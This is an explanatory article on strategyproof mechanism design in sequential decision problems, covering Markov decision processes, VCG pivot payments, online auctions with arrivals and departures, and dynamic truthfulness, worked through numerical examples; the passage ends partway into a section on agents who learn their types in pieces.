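# Strategyproofness in Sequential Decision Problems

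## What does it mean to report rewards truthfully to a planner?

A rule for making decisions on behalf of several people is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misstating their preferences, whatever the others say. The concept comes from social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into one decision, and from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who will pursue their own interests. Most of the classical results concern a single decision, such as an election, an auction, or whether to build a bridge. But many decisions come in a series. If a hospital gives its operating theatre to one department this week, that changes next week's waiting lists, and the hospital will want to ask the departments again. The standard model of such a series is the Markov decision process.

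In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is in some state at each step, a decision-maker takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action in each state, and it may take the history into account. How good a policy is depends on whose interests count. A person's *reward function* gives the value they get from each action in each state, and their *return* under a policy is the total reward they can expect from it. Many authors discount later rewards by a constant factor per period.

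A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how many times, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the matching reward and adding up the products gives the policy's return. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use this form, with frequencies in place of counts, for several *agents*, meaning people or systems that share one MDP but have their own reward functions. A policy's *social welfare* is the sum of the agents' returns. A decision-maker who knew all the reward functions could add them together and compute the best policy for the total.

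The decision-maker, or *planner*, does not know the agents' rewards and has to ask for them. In *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), the agents take no actions in the MDP and choose only which rewards to report. An agent's *type* is everything it privately knows, which for now is just its reward function. Its *report* is what it tells the planner about its type, true or false. A *mechanism* is the announced rule that turns the reports into actions and, where the planner can charge or pay agents, into payments. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, assume that the planner commits to the whole rule at the start. Without that commitment, agents would have to guess what the planner will do with their reports.

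Now the exact definition. Let r be an agent's true reward function, r′ any other reward function, and q the reports of everyone else. Write π(r, q) for the policy that the planner adopts on hearing r and q, p(r, q) for what the agent then pays, and V for the agent's return reckoned with the true rewards r. The mechanism is *strategyproof* if for every agent, and for all r, r′ and q,

V(π(r, q)) − p(r, q) ≥ V(π(r′, q)) − p(r′, q).

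V is the same on both sides of the inequality because a lie changes what the planner does but not the agent's real interests. The inequality has to hold for every q, including a q full of lies, so an honest agent doesn't need to consider whether the others are honest. Because the inequality is weak, a planner who ignores all reports and always does the same thing runs a strategyproof mechanism, though a useless one. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives this definition for one-time decisions and treats "incentive compatible", "strategyproof" and "truthful" as synonyms. With repeated reports, the terms are no longer interchangeable, since weaker forms of truthfulness are often all that a planner can get.

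### Ana and Ben

A planner must put a facility at site L or site R, where it will serve for two periods. The choice is final, and nobody discounts the later period. Ana gets 2 from site L in the first period and nothing otherwise. Ben gets 1 from site R in the first period and 4 in the second, and nothing from L.

| Site | Ana, period 1 | Ana, period 2 | Ben, period 1 | Ben, period 2 | Social welfare |
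|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

This is a small MDP. Its starting state has two actions, one leading to the state "open at L" and the other to "open at R", and the facility then stays open at that location. If both agents report their rewards truthfully, a planner who maximises social welfare picks R.

Suppose Ana claims L is worth 6 to her. The planner compares 6 with 5 and picks L. Ana's return rises from 0 to 2, Ben's falls from 5 to 0, and social welfare falls from 5 to 2. Any claim above 5 would have worked, and Ben could claim 50 if he suspected Ana of exaggerating. Nisan similarly observes that if a single item goes free of charge to whoever names the highest value for it, everyone gains by exaggerating.

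A lie like this can also destroy almost all the welfare. If L had been worth only 0.01 to Ana, the same lie would still have benefited her, and welfare would have dropped from 5 to 0.01. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved a similar result for a method of training AI systems on people's judgements. Several people compare pairs of possible behaviours, and an algorithm infers their reward functions from the comparisons and computes a policy that should serve them all. In the worst case, a single strategic participant can push the welfare of the learned policy close to zero even though a good policy was available. In their example, the participant feigns a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the participant, cares about. Participants never state a reward function, so Kleine Buening and colleagues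 define a lie as answering the comparisons the way a person with different rewards would.

### Rescaling the reports

Ana's lie works by inflating a number, so an obvious remedy is to remove the inflation. Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling one agent's rewards may change which policy has the highest total, although the agent's own favourite policy stays the same. They also describe a normalisation that shifts and scales each agent's returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They are concerned with the lack of a common unit for different people's rewards, not with lying. But the normalisation also cancels Ana's exaggeration, because L scores 1 and R scores 0 whether she reports 2 or 6.

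It does so at a price, since Ben's two numbers become 0 and 1 as well, and the planner now faces a tie between a site worth 2 and a site worth 5. With three options it does not even stop the lying. Let there be three sites x, y and z, with these returns after rescaling:

| Agent | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The planner picks y. If Ana claims that y is worth 0 to her, the sums become 1.5 for x and 1 for y, and the planner picks x, which gives Ana 1 instead of 0.6. Her false report already ranges from 0 to 1, so rescaling does not change it.

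Ana did not need to go as low as 0 for y, since any claim below 0.5 is enough. At 0.4 she still reports her true ranking of x above y above z, and misreports only how close her second choice comes to her first. Ben can retaliate by claiming that x is worth 0 to him. If Ana has also claimed 0 for y, the two sites tie at 1 and the planner cannot tell which compromise was better.

### False reports that do no harm

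Some false reports don't change the planner's choice, and identifying them helps show what the planner needs to know. Ben could report that R gives him 5 in the first period and 0 in the second. Both numbers are false, but their total is correct, so the planner still picks R.

The general form of this goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they studied how to give a learning program extra rewards as hints without changing its optimal behavior. They assigned each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. They showed that this preserves the optimal policies whatever the potentials are and that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change does so in every MDP.

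This is because the potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains in the return along any path. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, the negative of the average potential of the starting state. In Ben's case γ is 1, the state "open at R" has potential 4, and all other states have potential 0. His first-period reward becomes 1 + 4 = 5 and his second becomes 4 − 4 = 0. The starting potential is 0, so no return changes. If the starting state had potential −10, Ben would report 10 more for every policy. The planner would compare 12 for L with 15 for R, and the gap would still be 3.

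Ben has to alter his report consistently. If the planner could also move the facility away from R after the first period, his new reward function would need to include −4 for that move. If he left it out, he would overstate the value of the policy of opening at R and then leaving, which is worth only 1 to him.

When a planner serves only one agent, a false report is harmless if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a complete list of the changes that keep the order. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: adding potentials, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, and shifting reward between the possible next states of an action so that its expected reward stays the same. For example, if a facility is equally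 likely to turn out busy or quiet, a reward of 4 either way can be replaced by 8 if it is busy and 0 if it is quiet.

But that list includes Ana's lie. She multiplied all her rewards by three, which kept her true order of the two sites, and the planner still went wrong. When a planner adds up several agents' returns, the harmless reports are those that preserve the differences between each agent's returns. Potentials and shifting rewards between next states preserve these differences, but multiplication does not. An agent therefore reports truthfully if her reported rewards give the true differences between returns, even if the individual rewards differ from her true ones.

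Whether a constant shift in reported rewards matters depends on the planner's aim. It doesn't change the choice of a welfare-maximising planner, but it can change the choice of a planner who wants to make the worst-off agent's return as high as possible. With honest reports, L and R tie for this second planner, since each leaves someone with 0. If Ben reports a return 10 lower for every policy, the lowest reported return is −10 under L and −5 under R, so the planner picks R and Ben gets the site.

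### What holds for one-time decisions

There are two classical theorems about single decisions, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both apply more widely because of the *revelation principle*. In any mechanism where each agent has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), the planner can instead ask the agents for their types and play those strategies for them. Honest reporting is then dominant and leads to the same decisions and payments. To learn what planners can achieve in dominant strategies, we therefore only need to study strategyproof mechanisms.

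In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a discouraging result, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a planner must choose one of at least three alternatives without using chance or money. If each agent may rank the alternatives in any order, and every alternative wins for some set of reports, then the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent always gets their first choice.

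Each premise is necessary. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the example of drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice, which gives no voter a reason to lie. He counted this among the unattractive examples, and proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over rules nearly as crude.

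Nisan's proof uses a condition equivalent to strategyproofness. A rule that picks one alternative from the agents' rankings is strategyproof exactly when it is *monotone*, meaning that if one agent's change of report moves the choice from a to b, that agent must have ranked a above b before the change and b above a after it. Ana's lie about the three sites violates this condition. She moved the choice from y to x by lowering y from 0.6 to 0.4, but she ranked x above y in both reports.

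Gibbard's theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) applies to numerical reports as well as rankings, because it covers every "game form", meaning any procedure in which the participants' moves determine an outcome. Adding up rescaled returns, with a fixed order for breaking ties, is a game form with three possible outcomes and no dictator, so some agent with some preferences must lack a dominant strategy. It is a separate question how far the theorem applies to MDPs, where the planner can randomize over actions and the model limits which preferences over policies can occur.

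Suppose the planner can charge agents money, and a payment of 1 lowers an agent's well-being by exactly as much as a reward of 1 raises it. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the planner takes the decision that maximises welfare according to the reports and charges each agent an amount that depends on the others' reports. In the best-known version, each agent pays the *pivot payment*, which is the loss its presence causes the others. Nisan's formula for this payment is the highest total the others could have had without the agent, minus the total they get from the decision taken.

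With honest reports, the planner picks R. Ana would have had 2 from L without Ben and gets 0 with him, so Ben pays 2 and nets 3. Ana pays nothing because her presence doesn't reduce Ben's reward. If she instead claims 6 for L, she gets her site, but Ben loses 5 because of her, so she pays 5 for something worth 2 and nets −3. Ben can't gain by misreporting either. Any report that values R above 2 leaves his payment at 2, and a report below 2 loses him the site. When a single item is for sale, the same formula makes the winner pay the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's auction.

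To prove that truthful reporting is optimal, let V(π) be an agent's true return from a policy π and W(π) the others' total reported return. After the pivot payment, the agent is left with V(π) + W(π) for the chosen policy, minus the highest value W could have taken without the agent. The agent's report cannot affect that last term, so the agent does best when the planner chooses a policy that maximises V + W. The planner maximises the reported V plus W, so a truthful report leads it to choose such a policy. This holds even if the others misreport. If Ben reported a total of 1 for R, the truth would still be Ana's best reply, and it would win her L at a charge of 1.

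The planner has to keep the payments or pass them to someone whose report cannot affect the amount. If Ben's 2 went to Ana to compensate her for not getting her site, she would do well to claim that L is worth 4.9, because R would still win and Ben would pay her 4.9. The mechanism also works only for maximizing social welfare, and it requires agents to report once, before anything has happened. Bergemann and Välimäki describe pivot payments for agents whose types change and who report in every period, but these guarantee honesty only in a weaker, *ex post* sense.

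## What happens when each agent reports only once?

Suppose all the agents report their whole reward functions before the first action, and the planner then announces one policy and follows it to the end. The reports influence only one choice, the choice of policy, however many steps the MDP has. The policies are the alternatives, as the two sites were for Ana and Ben, and an agent's value for each policy is its expected return, which already averages over chance events.

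With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2^50 ways to fix an action for every state at every step, so the planner has more than a quadrillion alternative policies to choose from. The agents don't have to rank them. Each agent reports 100 rewards, one for each action in each state at each step, and the planner computes the returns from these and the transition probabilities. The planner doesn't have to list the policies either. For any policy, the sum of the agents' returns equals the return on the sum of their reward functions, so the planner can add up the reward functions and solve a single-agent MDP.

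Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, define pivot payments for this setting. Write V(π; r) for the return of policy π when the rewards are r. Let r be an agent's true reward function, r′ the one it reports, and Q the sum of everyone else's reported reward functions. The planner adopts the policy π′ that maximises V(π; r′ + Q) and charges the agent

max V(π; Q) − V(π′; Q),

where the maximum runs over all policies. To find the charges, the planner has to solve one further MDP per agent, with that agent's rewards left out. Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, call this the Markov VCG mechanism.

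The mechanism is strategyproof for the same reason as its one-time version. The agent's payoff is its true return minus the charge:

V(π′; r) + V(π′; Q) − max V(π; Q) = V(π′; r + Q) − max V(π; Q).

The agent cannot affect the last term, and a planner who is told r chooses the policy that maximises the rest, whatever Q is. If rewards are never negative, an honest agent is never worse off for taking part, because the best total with its rewards included is at least as large as the best total without them. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) contains the same result for MDPs that run forever, where agents care about their average reward.

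Ana and Ben face the same charges as in the one-time decision. Ana would pay 5 for L, because Ben would lose 1 in the first period and 4 in the second, and Ben pays 2 for R. Suppose the planner instead held a pivot auction for the first period alone, even though the site can't be changed later. Ana would outbid Ben, 2 to 1, and pay only 1 for L, which leaves out the 4 Ben would lose in the second period. Ben would then do better by claiming that the first period is worth 5 to him, since he would win R for 2 and net 3. When the charges cover whole policies, he gets the same result by telling the truth.

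### What the proof takes for granted

The planner needs the right transition probabilities, because both the policy and the charges depend on them. Suppose the landlord at L ends the lease after one period with probability 0.9, and the facility then moves to R. Ben knows this, but the planner believes L is permanent. If Ben is honest, he pays 2 for R and nets 3. If he claims R is worth nothing to him, the planner opens at L and charges him nothing, and he can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the second period. This lie happens to raise social welfare from 5 to 5.6, because it corrects the planner's mistake. Other lies may lower welfare, because an agent's payoff includes the planner's mistaken estimate of the others' returns. Lyu and both groups of coauthors study planners who learn the probabilities from data, and they prove only approximate truthfulness.

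Agents must also know their reward functions at the start, though the rewards themselves may change over time, as Ben's do. A single report can fail when an agent learns something new along the way. Suppose the planner can move the facility after the first period, and Ana gets 1 from L in the second period. After the first period, Ben will learn whether a second period at R is worth 7.5 or 0.5 to him, with equal chances. At the start he can only report the average, 4, so the planner will always choose R for the second period, and half the time Ana loses 1 so that Ben can gain 0.5. The planner could ask Ben again, but if his charge is already settled, he will claim 7.5 in either case. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) gives the example of a taxi dispatcher whose drivers may lie about where they are. A driver's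 location keeps changing, so a payment that rewards one honest report on arrival gives the driver no reason to report honestly afterwards.

Money has to matter equally to everyone. Suppose Ben is poor, and paying one unit hurts him as much as losing three units of reward. Getting R at a price of 2 then leaves him with 5 − 6 = −1, so he is better off claiming that R is worth less than 2. In effect he reports what he would pay for R, which is 5/3. The planner then maximises the agents' total willingness to pay, and Ana gets her site even though her reward is smaller than Ben's.

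Finally, the planner has to stick to what it announced. Once Ben reports that R is worth 5 to him, a planner who cares about revenue could drop the announced charge of 2 and ask for 4.9. If Ben expects this, he will report the lowest value that he thinks will still beat Ana. A planner who cares only about welfare has no such reason to abandon its policy halfway, because the rest of an optimal policy is still optimal from any state it leads to.

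### Agents who come and go

Often the planner can't collect all the reports first, because some agents haven't arrived when the first action is due. In *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, Friedman and Parkes (2002) consider a café with a limited number of wireless connections and no reservations. A customer's type now includes an arrival time, which the customer can misreport. If the current price is high, a customer already in the café can wait and announce their presence once the price has dropped. Each customer still reports only once, at any time they choose after arriving.

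Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, shows how this defeats an auction that would be strategyproof if it took place only once. Jane can make one ice cream cone per hour, and a cone melts if she doesn't sell it. Every hour she sells the cone to the highest bidder who has not had one yet, at the second-highest bid. Three buyers turn up:

| Buyer | Present in | Value of a cone | Price in hourly auctions | Lowest winning report |
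|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hours 1 and 2 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | hours 1 and 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | hour 2 | 60 | no cone | no cone |

If all three are honest, buyer 1 pays 80 in the first hour. If buyer 1 instead stays silent until the second hour, buyer 2 takes the first cone and buyer 1 then pays only 60. Bidding 61 in the first hour would work equally well. In a single auction a bidder can't change the price it faces, but here buyer 1 can choose which auction to compete in.

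Jane can remove the temptation by charging each winner the lowest value they could have reported and still got a cone at some point during their stay. Buyer 1 would have won with anything above 60, so buyer 1 pays 60 whether or not they wait. Jane has to collect the money when the buyer leaves, since later bids can affect the price.

### Which rules allow such prices

This price works only if the planner's allocation rule is *monotone*, meaning that an agent who wins with some report would also win if it reported a higher value and a stay that covers at least the same period. *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that a rule can be made strategyproof by some choice of prices if and only if it is monotone. The proof assumes that agents can shorten their stay in their reports but cannot lengthen it, that losers pay nothing and that winners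 never pay more than they bid.

To see why monotonicity is necessary, suppose a buyer who reports 70 for hour 2 alone gets a cone, while one who reports 100 for both hours gets none. The winner pays at most 70, so a buyer who values a cone at 100 in either hour does better by claiming 70 for hour 2. This argument assumes that losers receive no money. Parkes describes a rule that is truthful but not monotone, because the planner pays the patient agent 100 for not getting a cone.

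Now suppose the rule is monotone and the planner charges the lowest winning value for the stay that the agent reported. The agent's reported value doesn't affect this price. Reporting a shorter stay can't lower it, because any value above the price for the shorter stay would also win with the longer one. So no report the agent can make gives it a lower price than an honest report does. If its true value exceeds that price, an honest report wins the good at the lowest price it can get. If its true value is below that price, it could win only by paying more than the good is worth to it.

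Unlike with pivot payments, an agent's report here can change the price of a given decision, since buyers who say they will stay longer may pay less. This is strategyproof only because buyers cannot exaggerate their stay. Suppose buyer 1 values a cone at 90 and is present only in hour 1. If buyer 1 reports truthfully, the price is 80, because buyer 2 also wants the first cone. If buyer 1 could claim to stay for both hours, they would still get the first cone but pay only 60. The planner can sometimes rule out such claims, for example when a tour group's bus leaves at a known time. For computing jobs, the planner can run the job early and hold back the result until the reported departure. Parkes proves that if the planner can do neither, no deterministic strategyproof auction that never charges more than the bid can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare.

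Monotonicity in arrival times can fail in less obvious ways. In an example from Parkes, a planner has one item and six buyers. The planner watches the first two reports, then sells to the next buyer whose value beats the best so far, and charges that earlier best value. Buyer 1 arrives in period 1 with a value of 6, and three others arrive in periods 3, 4 and 6 with values of 2, 4 and 8. The fourth buyer gets the item for 6. If buyer 1 had waited until period 5, the first two reports would have been 2 and 4, and buyer 1 would have got the item for 4. Parkes fixes this by offering the item, after the second report, to the best bidder so far if that bidder is still present, at the second-best bid. Buyer 1 then wins immediately and pays 2. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, call an auction time-strategyproof if nobody gains by lying about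 arrival or departure, and value-strategyproof if nobody gains by lying about value. Without the fix, Parkes's rule is value-strategyproof but not time-strategyproof.

The same reasoning covers reports with more parts. *Online Mechanism Design for Cloud Computing* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2014) applies it to customers who report how many machines their job needs, for how long, and what it is worth to them. Monotonicity then also means that a winning job would still win if it needed fewer machines or less time. But Liu and colleagues assume that customers don't lie about when a job becomes available or when it is due.

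Requiring honesty loses some welfare in Jane's case. If one buyer values a cone at 1 and can only stay for an hour, and another values it at 1.01 and can stay for two, Jane's rule serves the patient buyer first and loses the other. Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that the rule always achieves at least half of the welfare possible with perfect foresight. Any buyer whom Jane wrongly leaves out was present when she served somebody with at least as high a value, so each sale can be matched with at most one missed buyer, whose value is no higher. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee more than half. Parkes reports that a planner can guarantee about 62 per cent without the honesty requirement, but the rule that does so is not monotone. For the single item, requiring honesty does not lower the best possible guarantee. If there are many buyers and their values are assigned at random,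 the repaired rule achieves on average at least about 37 per cent of the highest value, and according to Balkanski and colleagues no rule can guarantee more, strategyproof or not.

### Forecasts and secrecy

These auctions are fully strategyproof because each agent wants only one thing, and the planner makes one final decision about whether the agent gets it. A report can therefore change only whether the agent wins and what it pays. The planner also needs no forecast of who will come next. Having a single result per agent matters more than forbidding the planner to interrupt. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also have a strategyproof rule that lets the planner interrupt a job for a more valuable one, though it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible welfare.

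When agents care about a whole sequence of decisions, the pivot payment is again the natural candidate. But the proof for whole policies used every agent's report, and here some reports have yet to arrive. In *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes and Singh treat the arrival of agents as part of the MDP, so the planner can use a forecast in place of the missing reports and choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. In one version of their mechanism, the planner collects pivot payments at the end, based on the reports that came in.

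Suppose a café has one connection for the noon hour. A morning customer values it at 4 and needs an answer by eleven. Half the time a customer who values it at 10 turns up at noon, and otherwise nobody does. Keeping the connection free is worth 5 on average, so the planner turns the morning customer away. If he claims 6 instead, he gets the connection, and at the end of the day he pays whatever the noon customer reported. If noon customers are honest, he pays 5 on average and loses 1 by lying. But if noon customers who value it at 10 always report 2, he pays 1 on average and gains 3 by lying. The mechanism is therefore only *Bayesian truthful*, meaning that honesty is best on average if the other agents are honest and everyone shares the correct forecast.

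The planner must also be able to postpone decisions. Suppose the morning customer could wait, but the planner always decides at eleven. He gets nothing if he reports honestly, but if he waits until noon to report, he gets the connection free whenever nobody else comes, which is worth 2 to him on average. Parkes and Singh show that honesty fails whenever agents have some patience and the planner could do better by delaying, because agents can then create the delay themselves by reporting late.

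Full strategyproofness returns if the planner's rule would still be the best one in hindsight. Friedman and Parkes give the example of a café that can disconnect and reconnect customers at no cost, where each customer values every minute equally. The best policy is then always to serve the customers who report the highest values, no matter who arrives later. The pivot payments amount to a continuing auction in which the customers served each pay the highest value reported by those not served.

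Even Jane's auction is strategyproof only if the bids are secret. Parkes imagines that buyer 3 can see the earlier bids and decides to bid 1,000 if someone has bid 100, and 60 otherwise. If buyer 1 honestly bids 100, buyer 3 outbids buyer 1 for the second cone, and the first one costs 80. If buyer 1 bids 90, the price is 60. Buyer 3's plan is foolish, since it can lead to paying 80 for a cone worth 60, but strategyproofness requires honesty to be best against foolish plans too. A weaker guarantee still holds when bids are visible. As long as buyer 3 is honest, honesty is also best for buyer 1, whatever buyer 3's value turns out to be.

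## Why is truthfulness harder when reports continue?

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) point out in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* that if agents keep receiving private information after the first period, a mechanism that collects reports only once cannot produce the welfare-maximising decisions. From here on, an agent's type may change from one period to the next, and each report is about the agent's current type.

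Some types change regardless of what the planner does. In one example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, a firm's cost this period is a fixed fraction of last period's cost plus a fresh random shock. Other types change because of what the planner decides. The same survey describes an employer who learns how productive a worker is only in the periods when it employs that worker, so the planner can't get a better report without making the match. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2007) describes a buyer whose first-period consumption may form a habit, which changes how much she values the good in the second period.

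Asking for reports again is useful in Ana and Ben's case if the facility can move after the first period and Ben then learns whether having it at R in the second period is worth 7.5 or 0.5 to him. If he reports truthfully, the planner can move the facility to L when his value is low, which raises average welfare in the second period from 4 to 4.25.

Sometimes a planner does better by waiting for a second round of reports. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey describes a planner with one item and two bidders. The first bidder knows the item is worth 0.5 to him. The second will learn next period whether it is worth 1 or 0 to her, say with equal chances. If the planner sells now, welfare is 0.5. If the planner waits, the item goes to the second bidder if it is worth 1 to her and to the first otherwise, so expected welfare is 0.75, or 0.675 after a ten per cent discount for the delay.

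### Bills that stop at the end of the period

Charging agents period by period, as their reports arrive, can reward lying when a decision also affects later periods. In the earlier case where the site is final, suppose the planner chooses the site with the highest reported total over both periods but charges each agent only for the loss it causes the other in the current period. If Ana is honest, the planner picks R and she gets nothing. If she claims that L is worth 6 to her, the planner picks L, Ben loses his first-period reward of 1, and Ana pays 1 for something worth 2 to her. She gains 1 by lying, and welfare falls from 5 to 2.

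The planner made the right choice given the reports, whereas the auction for the first period alone led to a short-sighted choice. Here only the price is too low, because it leaves out Ben's loss of 4. The second-period payment leaves it out too. By then the facility is at L for good, so Ben would get nothing in that period with or without Ana, and a pivot payment calculated from that state is zero.

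More generally, Cavallo and colleagues warn that if the planner calculates each charge from the state the process has reached, an agent may misreport early to steer the process into a state where the others have no reward left to lose, and so reduce its own charge. They therefore require that an agent's report at one step not be used to calculate its own charges at later steps.

A one-period price can also be too high. Bergemann and Välimäki's 2010 paper considers a facility that completes one task per period. Suppose agents A and B have tasks worth 10 and 8, and each period of delay reduces a task's value by ten per cent. If A goes first, B loses the current slot, so A's one-period price is 8. But B's task is only delayed by one period, so the harm to B is 8 − 7.2 = 0.8. If A reports honestly and pays 8, it gains 2. If A claims a value of 7 instead, it goes second, pays nothing because no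 competitor is left, and gains 9. Total welfare then falls from 17.2 to 17.

In these examples, everyone's future rewards are known from the start, so the planner could calculate the price from the information it had. That stops being true when types change. Suppose Ben's second period at R will be worth either 7.5 or 0.5. On the day the planner opens at L for good, nobody knows whether Ana's harm to Ben is 8.5 or 1.5. The planner could wait and ask him, but with the facility fixed at L, his answer would no longer affect him. Ana's payment would then depend on a number that Ben has no reason to report accurately. The planner could instead charge Ana the average harm, 5, on the day of the decision, but it would need the correct probabilities to do so. A later section describes payments that include expected future harm.

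### Lies that depend on what an agent has learned

The other difficulty is that agents can learn about one another from earlier reports and decisions. Athey and Segal call a lie that depends on this information a *contingent deviation*. In their example, a seller and a buyer trade twice, and the planner sets the quantity each time. Supplying a quantity x costs the seller x²/(2θ1), so a higher θ1 means cheaper production. The seller knows θ1 from the start, and it does not change. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and θ2 in the second, and she learns θ2 between the two trades.

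If a unit is worth v, the surplus from trading x is vx − x²/(2θ1), which is largest at x = θ1v. The efficient trades are therefore θ1 in the first period and θ1θ2 in the second, and the second trade produces a surplus of θ1θ2²/2.

Pivot payments would cost the planner money here. No trade can happen without both agents, so the buyer would pay only the seller's cost, the seller would receive the buyer's full value, and the planner would have to cover the difference, which is the whole surplus from the trade. For one-time decisions, the classic solution is the *expected-externality payment*, due to Kenneth Arrow and, independently, to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Each agent pays or receives the average effect of its report on the other agent, averaged over the other's possible types. Because that amount depends only on the agent's own report, the planner can take it from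 or give it to the other agent without changing what the other agent wants to report, so all the money stays between the two agents.

The buyer therefore pays the seller's average cost. If she reports r, the second trade is θ1r, and she pays m·r²/2 for it, where m is the mean of θ1. Suppose first that she knows only the distribution of θ1. Then she expects a value of m·rθ2 from the trade, and her expected gain, m(rθ2 − r²/2), is largest at r = θ2, so she reports truthfully.

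But the first trade was exactly θ1, so she does know it. Her gain is now θ1rθ2 − m·r²/2, and her best report is r = θ2 × θ1/m. She exaggerates when the seller is cheaper than average and understates when the seller is dearer. With θ1 spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that m = 0.5, and a true θ2 of 0.5:

| Seller's θ1 | Buyer's report | Second trade | Buyer's second-period gain | Second-period surplus |
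|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.1375 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 (best) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 (honest) | 0.1 | −0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 (best) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.016 |

When θ1 is 0.8, the larger trade costs the seller far more than the buyer pays for it, because the buyer's charge is still based on an average seller. When θ1 is 0.2, that charge is too high, so the buyer reduces the trade.

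No fixed lie would earn the buyer more than honesty. Always reporting 0.8, whatever the seller's type θ1, would gain her 0.04 on average, against 0.0625 for honesty. Matching her report to θ1 gains her about 0.083. Before the first trade, honesty had to be her best choice only on average over θ1. Afterwards it has to be best for each θ1 she might have discovered, and it is best only when θ1 is 0.5.

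Bergemann and Välimäki's survey notes that agents who see less are easier to keep honest, so the planner might try to hide θ1 from the buyer. But Athey and Segal point out that an agent can usually infer something from the planner's decisions, even if the planner hides every report. Here the quantity delivered reveals θ1 completely. To conceal it, the planner would have to order the same first trade from every seller, and since sellers with θ1 near 0 have enormous costs, the best such trade is no trade.

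The planner could instead charge the buyer the seller's actual cost rather than the average. For the second trade she then pays θ1r²/2, and her gain, θ1(rθ2 − r²/2), is largest when she reports truthfully (r = θ2), whatever θ1 is. Her best report therefore no longer depends on what she has learned about the seller. But the seller receives this payment, which now depends on the θ1 it reported. The seller already receives the buyer's expected benefit from the trades, which makes it weigh her benefit against its own cost. Adding a refund of costs based on its report makes the seller want more trade than is efficient.

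Suppose θ1 is 0.3 and θ2 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. An honest seller expects 1.05 in payments and 0.35 in costs, for a net of 0.7. If it reports a θ1 of 0.45 instead, both trades grow by half, and it expects 1.575 in payments and 0.7875 in costs. Its expected net rises to 0.7875, while the expected surplus from the two trades falls from 0.35 to 0.2625. For any θ1, the seller's best report is 1.5θ1, as long as the planner accepts reports that high.

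If the buyer's charge is based on the average seller, the buyer has a reason to misreport, and if it is based on the seller's report, the seller does. The planner could avoid both problems by keeping the buyer's payment, but that takes money out of the relationship. Athey and Segal found payments that keep both agents honest without losing any money, which a later section explains.

Contingent deviations don't arise in three settings, because in each an agent learns nothing about the others that would affect its later reports. In the first, only one agent has private information. In the second, there are so many agents, with independent types, that everyone can predict the total in advance. In the third, each period stands alone, with fresh types and with rewards that don't depend on earlier decisions. For example, if the seller drew a new θ1 before the second trade, the first trade would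 tell the buyer nothing useful.

Learning the others' types also gives an agent no reason to lie when honesty is best whatever those types are, as it was for the buyer under the actual-cost charge. Pivot payments therefore keep agents truthful where expected-externality payments do not, but they have another weakness when other agents can react to an agent's report, as the next section shows.

### Agents who learn their types in pieces

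Continuing reports also make truthfulness easier in one respect, when compared with their natural one-time counterpart, a single report with many parts. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, observe that an agent who must report each part of its type before learning the next has fewer lies available than an agent who knows all the parts at once.

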